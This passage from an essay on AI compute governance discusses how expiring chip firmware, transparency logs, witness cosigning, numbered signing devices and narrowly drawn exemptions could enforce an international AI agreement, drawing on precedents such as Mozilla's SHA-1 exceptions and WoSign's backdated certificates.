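A release may also be published without anyone examining it. Hof and Carle describe a "hidden version" attack that follows all the logging rules. The attacker publishes a doctored release, delivers it to one victim, and then immediately publishes a clean release, which everyone else installs. The doctored release stays in the log, but few people have reason to look at it. Hof and Carle suggest a minimum time between releases, or an alert when two appear in quick succession. Under an AI agreement, somebody would similarly have to read each extension and ask why the approvers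 had signed it.

Apple already keeps a transparency log for the servers in Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing users' AI requests in the cloud. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (October 2024) reported that Apple had released tools that let outside researchers inspect the servers' software releases, check the log's consistency and run a release in a simulated environment. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* calls this approach "verifiable transparency". It is a useful precedent for logging the software on AI hardware. But Apple writes the software and runs the service, and the log is meant to reassure users about Apple, so the system doesn't have to deal with an owner who wants to keep the latest release off its own machines.

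### Witnesses and conflicting logs

A dishonest operator could keep two logs that agree up to day 59. In the public log, the next entry is version 8. In the private log, the next entry is A and B's extension, and version 8 never appears. Each log passes its own inclusion and consistency checks. *Contour* (2017), a design for logging software releases, calls this a split-view attack.

If two users can talk to each other, they can detect a split view by comparing roots. *Fortress* (2026) explains that this fails when all their messages travel through the server they are checking, because the server can alter or block the messages. An isolated AI chip has the same problem, because its owner controls everything that goes in or out. Somebody else has to compare the roots before the signed root reaches the chip.

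Witnesses can do this. A witness is an organisation, independent of the log's operator, that remembers the last root it signed. It co-signs a new root only if the operator supplies a consistency proof showing that the new log extends the old one. The chip accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) argues that this makes stolen keys much less useful for secret attacks, because a thief would have to show the forged statement to many witnesses before any device would accept it.

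Let m be the number of witnesses and w the number of signatures a chip requires. If two conflicting roots each have w signatures, at least 2w − m witnesses must have signed both, by the same count as for updates and extensions. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, that is at least three. Honest witnesses never sign conflicting roots, so two dishonest ones can't create a split view. The log also keeps working if two witnesses are unavailable, because the other five can still sign. CHAINIAC (Nikitin et al.) uses the same limits. To withstand f faulty witnesses, it needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 signatures, which gives seven and five when f is 2.

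These limits are only useful if the witnesses are independent of the approvers. Suppose A, B and C each appoint two witnesses and a neutral organisation supplies the seventh. A and B control four witnesses, one more than the number that must sign both logs, and if they could mislead the neutral witness, their private log would have the five signatures it needs. Requiring six signatures would mean that at least five witnesses had to sign both logs, more than A and B control. But C could then lock every chip that relied on an extension by telling its two witnesses not to sign.

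Adding two more neutral witnesses solves both problems. With nine witnesses and seven required signatures, a split view needs at least 14 − 9 = 5 double signers, and A and B together still have only four. C's two witnesses can't block a statement, because the other seven are enough. A and B could block one together, but the resulting deadlock would lock their own chips as well.

If a neutral witness did join A and B, the chips would accept the private log. As with a secret extension, the signatures would expose the culprits only if somebody obtained the private root from the hidden data centre.

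Witnesses also have to replace their keys sometimes, and a chip that has spent a year in storage will have only the old ones. In CHAINIAC, the outgoing group of witnesses signs a link to the incoming group's keys. A device can follow these links offline, and shortcuts between distant links keep the number of steps small. But if witnesses keep their retired keys, someone who obtained enough of them could sign a new statement for a chip that had never received the replacements. The IETF warns that a device with a wrong clock may accept an expired key as current. Witnesses should therefore destroy their old keys, and CHAINIAC requires this for its most important ones.

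### Signing devices that number every signature

Statements and logs help a chip detect that approvers have signed conflicting documents. Signing hardware, which Aarne and Petrie leave to further research, would prevent approvers from signing them. Each approver's private key would sit inside a flexHEG guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or time stamp to every update and extension it signed and keep a record of what it had signed. It could then reject any document whose lifetime or serial number conflicted with an earlier one.

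Serial numbers could help even if the device didn't refuse. Suppose A's device signed version 7 as number 40 and version 8 as number 41. A secret extension of version 7 would then be number 42. Before accepting the extension, a chip on version 7 could require every document that A's device had signed since number 40, so the owner would have to hand over number 41, which is version 8. This would work in a sealed building with no outside connection and no clock.

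A might instead sign the secret extension first, as number 41, and a chip that received it would find no gap. But when A later signed version 8 as number 42, C would see that number 41 was missing and could withhold its signature until A produced that document.

All of this assumes that A's key has only one counter. If A copied the key before putting it into the device, it could use the copy to sign a different document as number 41. Both signatures would be equally valid, and a chip that received one document could not detect the other. B and C would therefore need to account for every copy of A's key from the moment the key was created. They might watch the device generate the key and check beforehand that nobody could export it.

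However, a key that exists in only one device is easy to lose, and losing it would block every future update. Petrie recommends backing up signing keys, but here a backup restored with an old count could issue the same serial numbers twice. As a compromise, the backup could be split into pieces so that A could restore its key only with B and C present.

The signing device would also be in A's possession. To free 10,000 chips by force, A would have to defeat 10,000 enclosures, but by breaking open the signing device it could sign an extension for all of them. It might not have to open the device. According to the IETF, an attacker who controls a connected signing server can get false updates signed even if the key never leaves a secure module. The protection therefore depends on the code that decides which requests to refuse, and B and C would want to inspect that code as carefully as the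 chips' firmware.

### How the methods cope with failures

The table compares the methods under four kinds of failure. It assumes that the approvers don't control who signs the statements, and that the log's roots carry dates.

| Method | Isolated chip | Wrong clock | Colluding approvers | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live query with a nonce | Locks, because it can't send the question | Works if a cycle counter prompts the queries | Works unless they also control the server | Chip locks when its last reply runs out |
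| Dated statement | Works with one-way delivery | Accepts statements that are too old, without limit if the clock stops | Works unless they also control the signer | Chip locks when its last statement is too old |
| Witnessed log with dated roots | Works with one-way delivery | Same weakness as a dated statement | Works unless at least 2w − m witnesses sign both logs | Same as a dated statement; also happens if more than m − w witnesses stop signing |
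| Numbered signing devices | Works without messages | Serial numbers don't depend on the chip's clock | Works only if each key is in a single, intact device | No log needed, but a lost device blocks new updates |

Connected data centres could query a witnessed log live, which would remove most of the dependence on the clock. Isolated sites would need dated roots, and inspectors might reasonably insist on better protection for the clocks there. Either arrangement could also include numbered signing devices. A and B would then have to defeat their own signing devices and corrupt several witnesses to use a secret extension.

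None of these methods can correct a bug in version 7's own code that makes the chip skip the check. They also have no effect between days 60 and 90, when version 7 is still within its original lifetime and needs no extension.

### How long the old rules could last, and the cost of locking

With dated statements, an owner can keep using the last statement that named version 7 until it passes the chip's age limit, plus however many days the chip's clock is slow. If the limit is seven days and the clock is accurate, then after day 67 the chip will reject a statement from day 60, so the owner gains nothing from the secret extension that would begin on day 90.

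An owner can gain more by withholding statements if the approvers agree on version 8 during an extension. Suppose the talks fail at first, everyone runs version 7 on an honest extension, and all three approvers then sign version 8 on day 100. An owner who withholds later statements can keep running version 7 until day 107. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in that week, or a quarter of version 8's cap on a training run. A shorter limit would reduce this amount of computation but leave less time to repair the log if it failed.

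The table below shows the trade-off for a ten-day outage during a deadlock, when all 100,000 chips depend on an extension. It assumes that every chip received a statement just before the outage began.

| Oldest statement a chip accepts | Operations by 10,000 chips after version 8 is agreed | Chip-days lost in a ten-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 | 900,000 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 | 300,000 |
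| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0 |

A seven-day limit looks like a reasonable compromise if the chips are only used for research. It is harder to defend if a fault at another organisation would leave hospitals without their computers for three days. Locking only the research chips, or letting the others fall back to a baseline ruleset, would reduce the harm but bring back the problem of telling the two kinds of use apart.

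A state that had secretly freed its own chips could also cause an outage deliberately, by attacking the log during a deadlock and waiting for everyone else's chips to lock. Copies of existing statements would be easy to protect, because they carry their own signatures and any server can distribute them, but protecting the production of new ones would be harder. Hof and Carle suggest submitting entries to several logs and having users' computers require a quorum of them. If a chip needed two of three logs, one could fail without locking any chips, and one dishonest log couldn't hide version 8 by itself.

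The approvers could also keep an emergency route, in which the chip accepts an extension without a statement if A, B and C all sign it. Such an extension couldn't be a secret from any of them. This route would also help if version 8 turned out to have a serious fault. Otherwise, chips would refuse to extend version 7 because version 8 existed, and their owners would have to install the faulty release or let the chips lock. But the route needs every approver's consent, so it would help after an accident but not if one of the approvers had caused the outage.

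The chips would depend on a working institution for as long as they lasted. When a manufacturer will issue no more updates for a device, the IETF advises that the last valid firmware should have no expiry date, so that the device can keep working. Chips under an AI agreement couldn't be given such a version, because any owner who stayed on it could escape every later rule. If the agreement collapsed and the witnesses stopped signing, chips running on an extension would lock within a week under the seven-day limit, and the others would lock when their firmware expired.

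## Exemptions for particular chips and owners

If a hospital's scan-reading software crashes under version 8, an ordinary extension of version 7 would keep the hospital's chips running, but it would also help a laboratory that only wanted to avoid version 8's lower cap. An exemption could help only the hospital.

The danger depends on how many chips are exempt and for how long. At the speed assumed earlier, reaching version 8's cap of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, so a thousand exempt chips would need about 290 days.

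### Grounds for an exemption, and how owners could abuse them

Military laboratories and other isolated sites would probably be among the first to ask for exemptions. Isolation alone is a weak reason to grant one, because someone can carry version 8 into the building as a single file. A stronger reason is that an army may refuse to let equipment it relies on stop working on a date its rivals helped to set, or may want months to examine firmware those rivals helped to write. But an exempt military site is also a good place to hide a forbidden training run. If C had 3,000 exempt chips in one, it could move its largest job there and pass version 8's cap in just over three months. Aarne and Petrie think checking government and military AI projects could matter even more than checking commercial ones. They suggest that a data centre for such projects could stay cut off from outside networks and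 release only brief, verifiable statements of compliance, which would protect its secrets without exempting its chips.

The argument for exempting a hospital or an emergency service is that a lockdown could kill people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The likely abuse is relabelling. A company could register a research cluster as medical equipment, or a hospital could rent out its chips at night. The chip can't detect either. Aarne and Petrie point out, in discussing malicious use, that a flexHEG device has no reliable information about the real-world context of a computation, and the same is true when the purpose is good. An exemption can also outlast the need for it. A hospital that gets working software on day 100 has little reason to tell anyone if its exemption runs to day 180.

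Chips made before flexHEG have no guarantee processor and couldn't enforce version 8, so an agreement would have to exempt them at first. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries, after which manufacturers might recall some of the chips and add the missing hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that one version of flexHEG that could be added to existing chips would take less than two years to design and test. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find nearly all the chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them, but they warn that governments might press companies to falsify records. Owners could also stockpile old chips, or a state could make new ones without the hardware and pass them off as old.

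Chips in storage can install version 8 when they return to use, so they don't need an exemption from the rules. Their owners need permission to miss attestations, because a chip without power can't send one. Chips under repair may need an exemption, since a workshop may have to run version 7 to find out why version 8 won't start. An owner could abuse both allowances by listing working chips as stored or broken. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they switch on and off, mainly so that inspectors can ask about unexplained gaps. The same log would expose a chip that had been running for a month while listed as stored. They also want owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Neither measure helps with chips that an owner reports as lost.

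Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably leave out consumer GPUs altogether. The best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips, but they doubt that enough of these cards exist to support a large secret cluster, and anyone who bought a big share of the supply would attract attention. Recalling cards already in people's homes would also be impractical. To discourage stockpiling, they suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers, or putting a small tax on features that few gamers need, such as fast networking.

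The obvious way to abuse a consumer exemption is to sell data-centre chips as gaming cards. American export controls show how hard it is to keep consumer chips exempt. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the rules of October 2023 started requiring permission to export certain consumer GPUs.

Security researchers also have a good case for an exemption, because they can't find flaws in old firmware without running it. Aarne and Petrie propose giving them randomly selected devices to attack. A hundred such chips would be no use for a large training run, because in 90 days they could do only 3% of the work that version 8's cap allows. But Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model from the protected system. Sample chips should therefore carry keys that mark them as samples, so that other chips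 won't send them anything valuable.

An agreement might also excuse small sites from the update duty to save inspectors' time. Scher and Thiergart consider leaving out data centres with few AI chips, but point out that several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. If the agreement exempted sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, C could divide its 20,000 chips among 21 buildings. Training across sites is less efficient, so developers avoid it when they are allowed to use one big data centre. But a state already breaking the rules might accept the inefficiency, and Scher and Thiergart conclude that even relatively small sites may need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic, but their argument is mainly about home computers, which are much harder to combine than buildings with thousands of chips each.

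Small exemptions also add up. If C obtained 500 exempt chips on each of four grounds, the resulting 2,000 chips could reach version 8's cap in 145 days. The approvers could prevent this by giving each party one yearly allowance for all its exemptions. An allowance of 100,000 chip-days would be about a third of the cap. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar calculation, called compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours to have committed a violation.

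### Chips exempt from export licensing

American policymakers use "exemption" differently, to mean excusing chips from export restrictions because they contain governance hardware. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department requested proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and said it might exempt chips with such hardware from the controlled categories. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, considered the idea in 2024. CNAS proposes that the department define security and governance features and promise not to apply new restrictions to exported chips that have them, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to develop them.

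An export exemption excuses the seller from needing a licence, but it could in effect excuse the buyer from updates too. Suppose a manufacturer exports 10,000 chips without a licence because version 7 of the firmware limits how many of them can work together. The government later decides that the limit is too loose, and version 8 lowers it. If the exemption depended only on what the chips contained when they were exported, the buyer could keep the chips without installing version 8. The government could stop further sales, but the 10,000 chips would already be abroad.

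Governments should expect this. CNAS itself notes that developers need less hardware to reach a given dangerous capability as chips and algorithms improve, so a limit that was strict enough at export becomes too generous. It would be safer to exempt only chips whose firmware expires or that need operating licences. CNAS includes offline licensing among its examples, partly because it could force users to keep installing security fixes.

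A company that bought chips on the promise of no new restrictions might find that they can do less after an update, which makes the exemption less attractive to buyers. CNAS's proposal is about export rules, not firmware, so the Commerce Department would have to say whether a stricter ruleset broke the promise.

### Payment terminals and the end of SHA-1

Web browsers went through a similar process in 2016. Secure websites identify themselves with certificates signed by companies called certificate authorities, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Many authorities used SHA-1, a hash formula older than SHA-256 and no longer secure. The main worry was that an attacker could prepare two certificates with the same hash, so that an authority's signature on one would also be valid for the other. According to Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, an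 industry body, had since October 2014 prohibited authorities from issuing SHA-1 certificates on or after 1 January 2016.

Worldpay, a large payment processor, missed the deadline. As Markham (2016), in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*, explained on behalf of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Worldpay needed nine more SHA-1 certificates by the end of February. Without them, more than 10,000 payment terminals would stop working, because they couldn't use SHA-256 and Worldpay couldn't replace them in time. Mozilla proposed to allow the certificates on several conditions:

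- Worldpay's certificate authority, Symantec, had to publish each certificate in a public log and announce it.
- Symantec had to send Mozilla copies, so that Firefox could block certificates meant only for terminals.
- Each certificate could last no more than 90 days, and Mozilla could refuse a renewal.
- Symantec's auditor had to confirm that it had issued no other SHA-1 certificates.
- The exception covered Worldpay alone.

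Andrew Ayer, who took part in the public discussion, objected that many other companies might be in the same position and would learn that they needn't take deadlines seriously. He added that logging and blocking a certificate did nothing about a matching forgery that nobody had disclosed. Eric Mill thought Worldpay should buy its customers new terminals, whatever the cost. On the other side, a participant named Steve argued that nine more SHA-1 certificates added very little risk, because companies had obtained large numbers of them in the last weeks before the ban, all without Mozilla's conditions.

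Mozilla granted the exception. It noted that Worldpay had asked less than two weeks before needing an answer, and that the decision bound only Mozilla, so other browser makers could still treat the certificates as violations.

Google drafted a formal procedure for exception requests in June, and another payment processor, TSYS, used it that summer. First Data applied in September. In the email thread *SHA-1 exception request* (2016), Mozilla agreed to let First Data's certificates run until 31 December 2016. It reasoned that a later date would prolong the use of weak certificates and be unfair to companies that had updated on time. Coclin (2016), who had submitted the request, replied that First Data had wanted a date in March and should at least get the same terms as TSYS, whose certificates could last until 9 February. He argued that First Data was much larger and affected five times as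 many people.

According to the same *SHA-1 exception request* (2016) thread, First Data planned to deal with customers who were slow to update by switching its systems to the newer formula for short periods, during which outdated terminals couldn't process payments. The card company Visa put less pressure on its customers. Manufacturers had to stop selling outdated terminals by 30 April 2017, but shops could keep using ones they had already bought, with no end date. Markham (2016) replied with dismay to a participant who quoted this policy from Visa's website.

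### WoSign's backdated certificates

While other companies asked for exceptions in public, the Chinese certificate authority WoSign secretly gave some customers SHA-1 certificates. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with a start date in 2016 or later. A certificate authority chooses that date itself, and the cryptography doesn't tie it to the day of signing. WoSign issued certificates in 2016 but dated them December 2015.

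Anyone could find SHA-1 certificates that carried their true date. Reiss (2016) discussed a list from the public log that included certificates from issuers named after the US Defense Department. Backdated certificates didn't show up in such a search. Wilson records in *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date* that an outside researcher exposed the first of them by accident. In July 2016, the researcher was experimenting with a certificate tool from StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had quietly bought, and found that he could make WoSign sign his request.

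Mozilla then examined the log and found 62 suspicious certificates, all dated Sunday 20 December 2015. WoSign's staff normally made certificates of this type by hand during working hours, with a gap for lunch, but the times on these 62 were spread over the whole 24 hours.

Six of them also contained proof of backdating. Some certificates include a signed timestamp from the public log, which the authority has to obtain before it signs the certificate. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists one certificate dated 20 December whose timestamp was from 18 January. The gap between the two dates was at least ten days in all six, compared with at most 51 hours in every other certificate with such a timestamp that WoSign had issued.

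Mozilla found two more backdated certificates at StartCom. They belonged to Tyro, an Australian payment processor whose old SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016. Its usual supplier had sold it a SHA-256 replacement, which apparently didn't meet its needs. Tyro could have applied for an exception, as Worldpay had. Instead, a StartCom certificate dated 20 December 2015 appeared in the log on 8 June.

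WoSign at first denied most of the backdating. In October, it admitted to 64 backdated certificates, some deliberate and some the result of bugs, and said its chief executive had approved the ones for Tyro (Markham 2016, *WoSign*). Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had acted knowingly to get around browser restrictions. Mozilla (2016) blocked the backdated certificates and said it would eventually remove the authorities' root certificates from Firefox. It also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong, which had missed several of WoSign's violations.

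Mozilla also wanted to reject new certificates from both companies without breaking the thousands of websites that already used old ones. It proposed telling new certificates from old by their start date, the same field that WoSign had falsified. Mozilla acknowledged this weakness and threatened to immediately stop trusting all certificates from both companies if it found more backdating.

An exemption for older chips, or for owners who applied before a deadline, would have the same weakness if it relied on a date that the beneficiary or a friendly approver wrote. The date the document entered a public log would be much harder to falsify.

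### Trucks, encryption products and Secure Boot

When the United States made electronic logging of truck drivers' hours compulsory for most carriers in December 2017, the federal regulator let carriers that had already installed an older type of recorder keep using it until December 2019. The end date was the same for all of them, they didn't have to apply, and the rule gave them no way to renew. Eligibility depended on when the carrier had installed the recorder, so a company with poor or dishonest records might have claimed extra time it wasn't entitled to.

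The US National Institute of Standards and Technology set September 2026 for retiring its remaining FIPS 140-2 validations, which certify encryption products for government use under an old standard. The products will still work, but they will move to a historical list, and agencies can decide to keep them in existing systems. The equivalent for AI chips would be removing an old firmware version from the verifier's list of approved versions while letting chips run it indefinitely.

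Microsoft's experience with Secure Boot, the start-up check on Windows PCs, is closer to the firmware problem. In 2023, attackers were using old start-up programs with genuine Microsoft signatures to install malware, so Microsoft had to make PCs reject them. It introduced the block in stages and made the early stages optional, because a PC could fail to start from recovery disks that its owner hadn't updated. Microsoft's signing certificates from 2011 began expiring in June 2026. A PC without the replacements still starts, but it can't receive some later fixes to the start-up process. Owners can therefore take as much extra time as they like, and the delay mostly weakens their own security.

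None of these regimes faced a state with a strategic reason to cheat. WoSign wanted to please customers and avoid a bad audit, and it left clues that a competent intelligence service probably wouldn't have left. A web certificate is of little use unless a server sends it to other computers, which gives outsiders a chance to copy it into a log, whereas a chip in a sealed building needn't send proof of its exemption to anyone. Mozilla could also punish WoSign by changing Firefox without WoSign's permission. If every firmware update needs the signatures of A, B and C, none of them can change the firmware to punish another without that party's consent.

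### What a narrow exemption would contain

The Worldpay conditions are still a useful model for an exemption. Suppose C's hospitals can't run their scan-reading software on version 8 and need more time. A signed exemption could specify:

- the identities of 400 chips at four hospitals
- the number and hash of version 7, so that the exemption doesn't cover any other old release
- the reason, in enough detail for an inspector to check
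- an end date of day 120
- one possible renewal of 30 days, so that nothing continues past day 150
- a limit on performance, in this case groups of no more than 100 chips with a slow connection to anything outside the group

Even with the renewal, the 400 chips would get only 24,000 chip-days after version 7's normal expiry, or about 8% of the computation that version 8 allows for one training run. The exemption would take effect on the day it entered the public log, whatever date the signers wrote on it.

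Limiting the chips' connections would hinder a cheat more than the hospital, whereas slowing the chips would hurt both equally. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust it, while a finished model mostly receives questions and sends back answers. Scher and Thiergart describe 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside, which could serve text models but couldn't usefully join a larger training run. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 chips would need more than six years to reach 10^25 operations by themselves. Medical scans are larger than text, so a hospital would need a somewhat faster link.

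The chip can enforce some of these limits, but others need people on site.

| Limit | Can the chip enforce it? | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Named chips | Yes, by comparing the list with its own identity | Whether the chips are still at the hospitals |
| One version | Yes, by comparing hashes | Whether anyone has tampered with the chip |
| End date | Yes, if its clock is right | Whether anyone has tampered with the clock |
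| Renewal limit | Yes, if version 7 contains a final date | Whether the owner has asked again for different chips on the same grounds |
| Limited connections | Only if version 7's firmware already supports this | The network cables and switches |
| Stated reason | No | What work the chips do, and whether version 8 still causes the problem |
| Owner | No | Who really controls the site |

Like the limits on extensions, these checks have to be in version 7 from the start. If its designers left out the connection limit, inspectors might still be able to enforce one from outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access and monitoring, but not access to the owner's code.

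Version 8 can also help contain chips that don't run it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that research chips could block transfers of advanced models to devices that can't prove they run a recent enough version. If version 8 included that rule, the exempt hospital chips could keep reading scans but couldn't receive a new model from a laboratory's chips. Firefox's block on Worldpay's certificates worked similarly, since the terminals accepted the certificates but browsers rejected them.

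Identifying the owner is harder than identifying the chips. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained more than two million chips from the manufacturer TSMC through front companies. An exemption should therefore name the chips and their location, end automatically if they move, and require more than one inspection. Inspectors who saw the 400 chips on day 95 would want to see them again on day 115.

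Inspectors should also ask what the hospital has done to prepare for version 8. First Data's short interruptions showed its customers which terminals still needed work. The hospital couldn't copy this method directly, because a chip can't go back once it has installed version 8 and raised its minimum version. But the hospital could move a few of its 400 chips to version 8 early and test its software on those.

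The renewal limit will be the hardest condition to keep. If the software still doesn't work on day 150, the approvers must either break their own rule or let the hospital's chips lock. They could make the limit easier to keep by deciding at the start who will supply replacement equipment if the exemption runs out. Mill wanted Worldpay to do this for its customers. Supplying 400 chips that run the hospital's software under version 8 would probably be better for the parties than setting a precedent for unlimited renewals.

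## Who approves updates, extensions and exemptions

In the running example, three states with equal powers hold the signing keys, but a chip would work the same way whoever held them. The chip maker holds them today, and a single government or a larger body that votes could hold them instead.

### The chip maker

A chip maker knows its hardware best and can write and test firmware quickly. But it sells the chips, so it loses money when a rule makes them less useful. Petrie argues that chip makers probably shouldn't decide who gets an operating licence, because a company might grant one just to avoid the bad publicity of refusing. He would let them deliver licences that a regulator had already approved. A chip maker that controlled updates alone could also write a weak version of a rule, or delay fixing a flaw that its biggest customers liked.

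A manufacturer can still override a regulator that has its own key for licences. In Petrie's design, the chip reads the regulator's public key from the firmware, and the manufacturer signs the firmware. The manufacturer could therefore sign a release that contains a different key or skips the licence check. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could do the same, and a dishonest employee could add a backdoor, a hidden way around the controls. This would worry any regulator that didn't trust the company, and any rival state that didn't trust the company's home government.

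### One government

A single government acting alone could respond to a new danger within days because it wouldn't have to persuade partners. It could also write rules that favour its own companies, or shut down foreign chips during a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie add that if each government licenses the chips on its own territory, it gains a lot of power over individual users there.

One proposal is to accept a licence from any one of several major states, so an owner's chips would stop only if all of those states refused. But one lenient state could then keep smuggled chips running everywhere. Petrie, who worries more about stolen keys, suggests requiring perhaps two-thirds of the regulators to sign each licence. That would make false licences harder to obtain, but fewer refusals would be enough to shut an owner down.

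Control by one government can put off its allies too. CSIS compares AI chips with the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from buying it or reconsidered, partly because of American control through its software. Rivals would object more strongly. In November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called new American restrictions on AI chips "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Those restrictions limited who could buy or rent the chips. If the American government held a firmware key, it would also control what Chinese companies could do with chips they already owned.

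### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

China had already raised the possibility of hidden American controls. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and asked for an explanation and supporting evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature.

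Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, 2025). Geopolitechs also explains that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty, so the summons did not show that the chip had a backdoor. The regulator may also have had commercial motives. CSIS notes that the summons came only weeks after the United States reversed a restriction on H20 sales, and that Beijing has used American controls to justify investing in its own chip companies.

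Nvidia repeated its denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued that no chip should have such controls. Its main example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia prefers optional software that the customer controls and independent checks of its products' security.

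Nvidia's denial, even if true, applies only to the chips as they are now. Nvidia can sign new firmware, and Petrie proposed using such an update to add a shutdown mechanism to chips already in use. Owners can now refuse an update they distrust, but under a scheme with expiring firmware they would have to install it or lose the use of the chip.

Optional features can also become compulsory. A later TRT World report described Nvidia's location-checking software as optional for customers. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화* that the tool, Fleet Intelligence, already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Tracking a chip is very different from switching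 it off, but a suspicious buyer will notice that the seller changed the terms.

### Designs that rivals might trust

CSIS proposes that NIST, the US standards institute, should lead an independent review with industry and allies before the United States makes any chip controls compulsory. This review might satisfy allied buyers, but China would have little reason to treat an American agency as neutral.

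Aarne and Petrie consider what rival states might accept, and would prefer an open design from a non-profit project to a commercial one, because chip companies hurry their products to market and usually prepare for weaker attackers than a hostile state. Caliptra and OpenTitan, both open-source roots of trust, are possible starting points.

An open design can still contain a deliberate weakness that looks like an ordinary engineering choice. People have speculated that the NSA planted such weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie suggest a joint review in which the designers have to justify every choice, so that one with no good explanation stands out. Very suspicious states might still insist on designing the system together from scratch. Joint design would be most useful for the sealed enclosure, because reviewers can check software and chip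 logic much more thoroughly than physical defences once the design is finished.

If two rival blocs can't work together even on this, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would follow the same specification, everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor wouldn't be enough to break the rules. The blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc. They don't think the extra cost would rule out the idea if, for example, the security measures added 10% to the cost of an AI chip instead of 5%.

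This arrangement protects the rules better than it protects chip owners. Either bloc could hide a trigger in its own processor that made the outputs differ on command, and every rival chip that received the command would lock. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in a cheaper plan, in which each bloc makes the security parts for the other's chips. They think this plan might work for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing code could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

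A perfectly honest processor will still run whatever firmware the key holders approve, so the states also have to agree on who those are.

### A small group of states

If A, B and C must all sign every update, none of them can impose a rule on the others, but each can withhold its signature to extract concessions. All three could also agree on rules that suit their own industries and disadvantage everyone else's, so this arrangement would not reassure smaller states that own chips but have no key. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting those states act together as one additional approver. This would give them a veto, but they would need a way to decide among themselves when to use it.

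Unanimity also lets the most risk-tolerant approver determine how much risk everyone takes. Suppose version 7 allows training runs of up to 10^26 operations. A wants to lower the cap to 10^25, B would accept 3 × 10^25, and C sees no need for a change. The cap stays at 10^26. Aarne and Petrie point out that a larger group is generally more risk-tolerant, since it is more likely to include a state like C. For example, if each approver independently had a 90% chance of accepting a restriction, three approvers would all accept it 73% of the time, but ten would all accept it only 35% of the time.

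However, A also has a veto, so once a cap of 10^25 is in force, A can stop C from raising it again. C's tolerance for risk therefore prevails only while the existing rules are loose, which makes the first version especially important. Extensions also help C, because C can keep the old cap in force with B's signature when the talks fail.

### A larger body that votes

A larger body could pass updates by supermajority, requiring at least k of n votes. This would make agreement easier. If eight of ten members were enough and each again had a 90% chance of accepting, the restriction would pass 93% of the time. States might have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies would have enough influence to negotiate votes for themselves.

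A majority of states could approve an update that targets one state, for example by slowing down a type of chip or AI model that mainly that state uses, perhaps to make it share its technology. The states with the most advanced AI industries would have the most to lose, so Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to demand enough votes to block an update on its own.

If an update needs k of n votes to pass, n − k + 1 votes can block it. With 100 votes and a threshold of 67, a state needs 34 votes to have a veto, so at most two states can have one. With a threshold of 80, a veto takes only 21 votes. Three major states, A, B and C, could then have 21 votes each, leaving 37 for smaller states. An update would need the support of all three major states and at least 17 of the other 37 votes.

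Aarne and Petrie do see a reason to let a supermajority overrule a major state, because it might prevent that state from becoming too powerful. States could accept this if they were unsure enough which of them it would be used against, so it would be easier to negotiate before any state had a clear lead in AI.

### From proposal to installation

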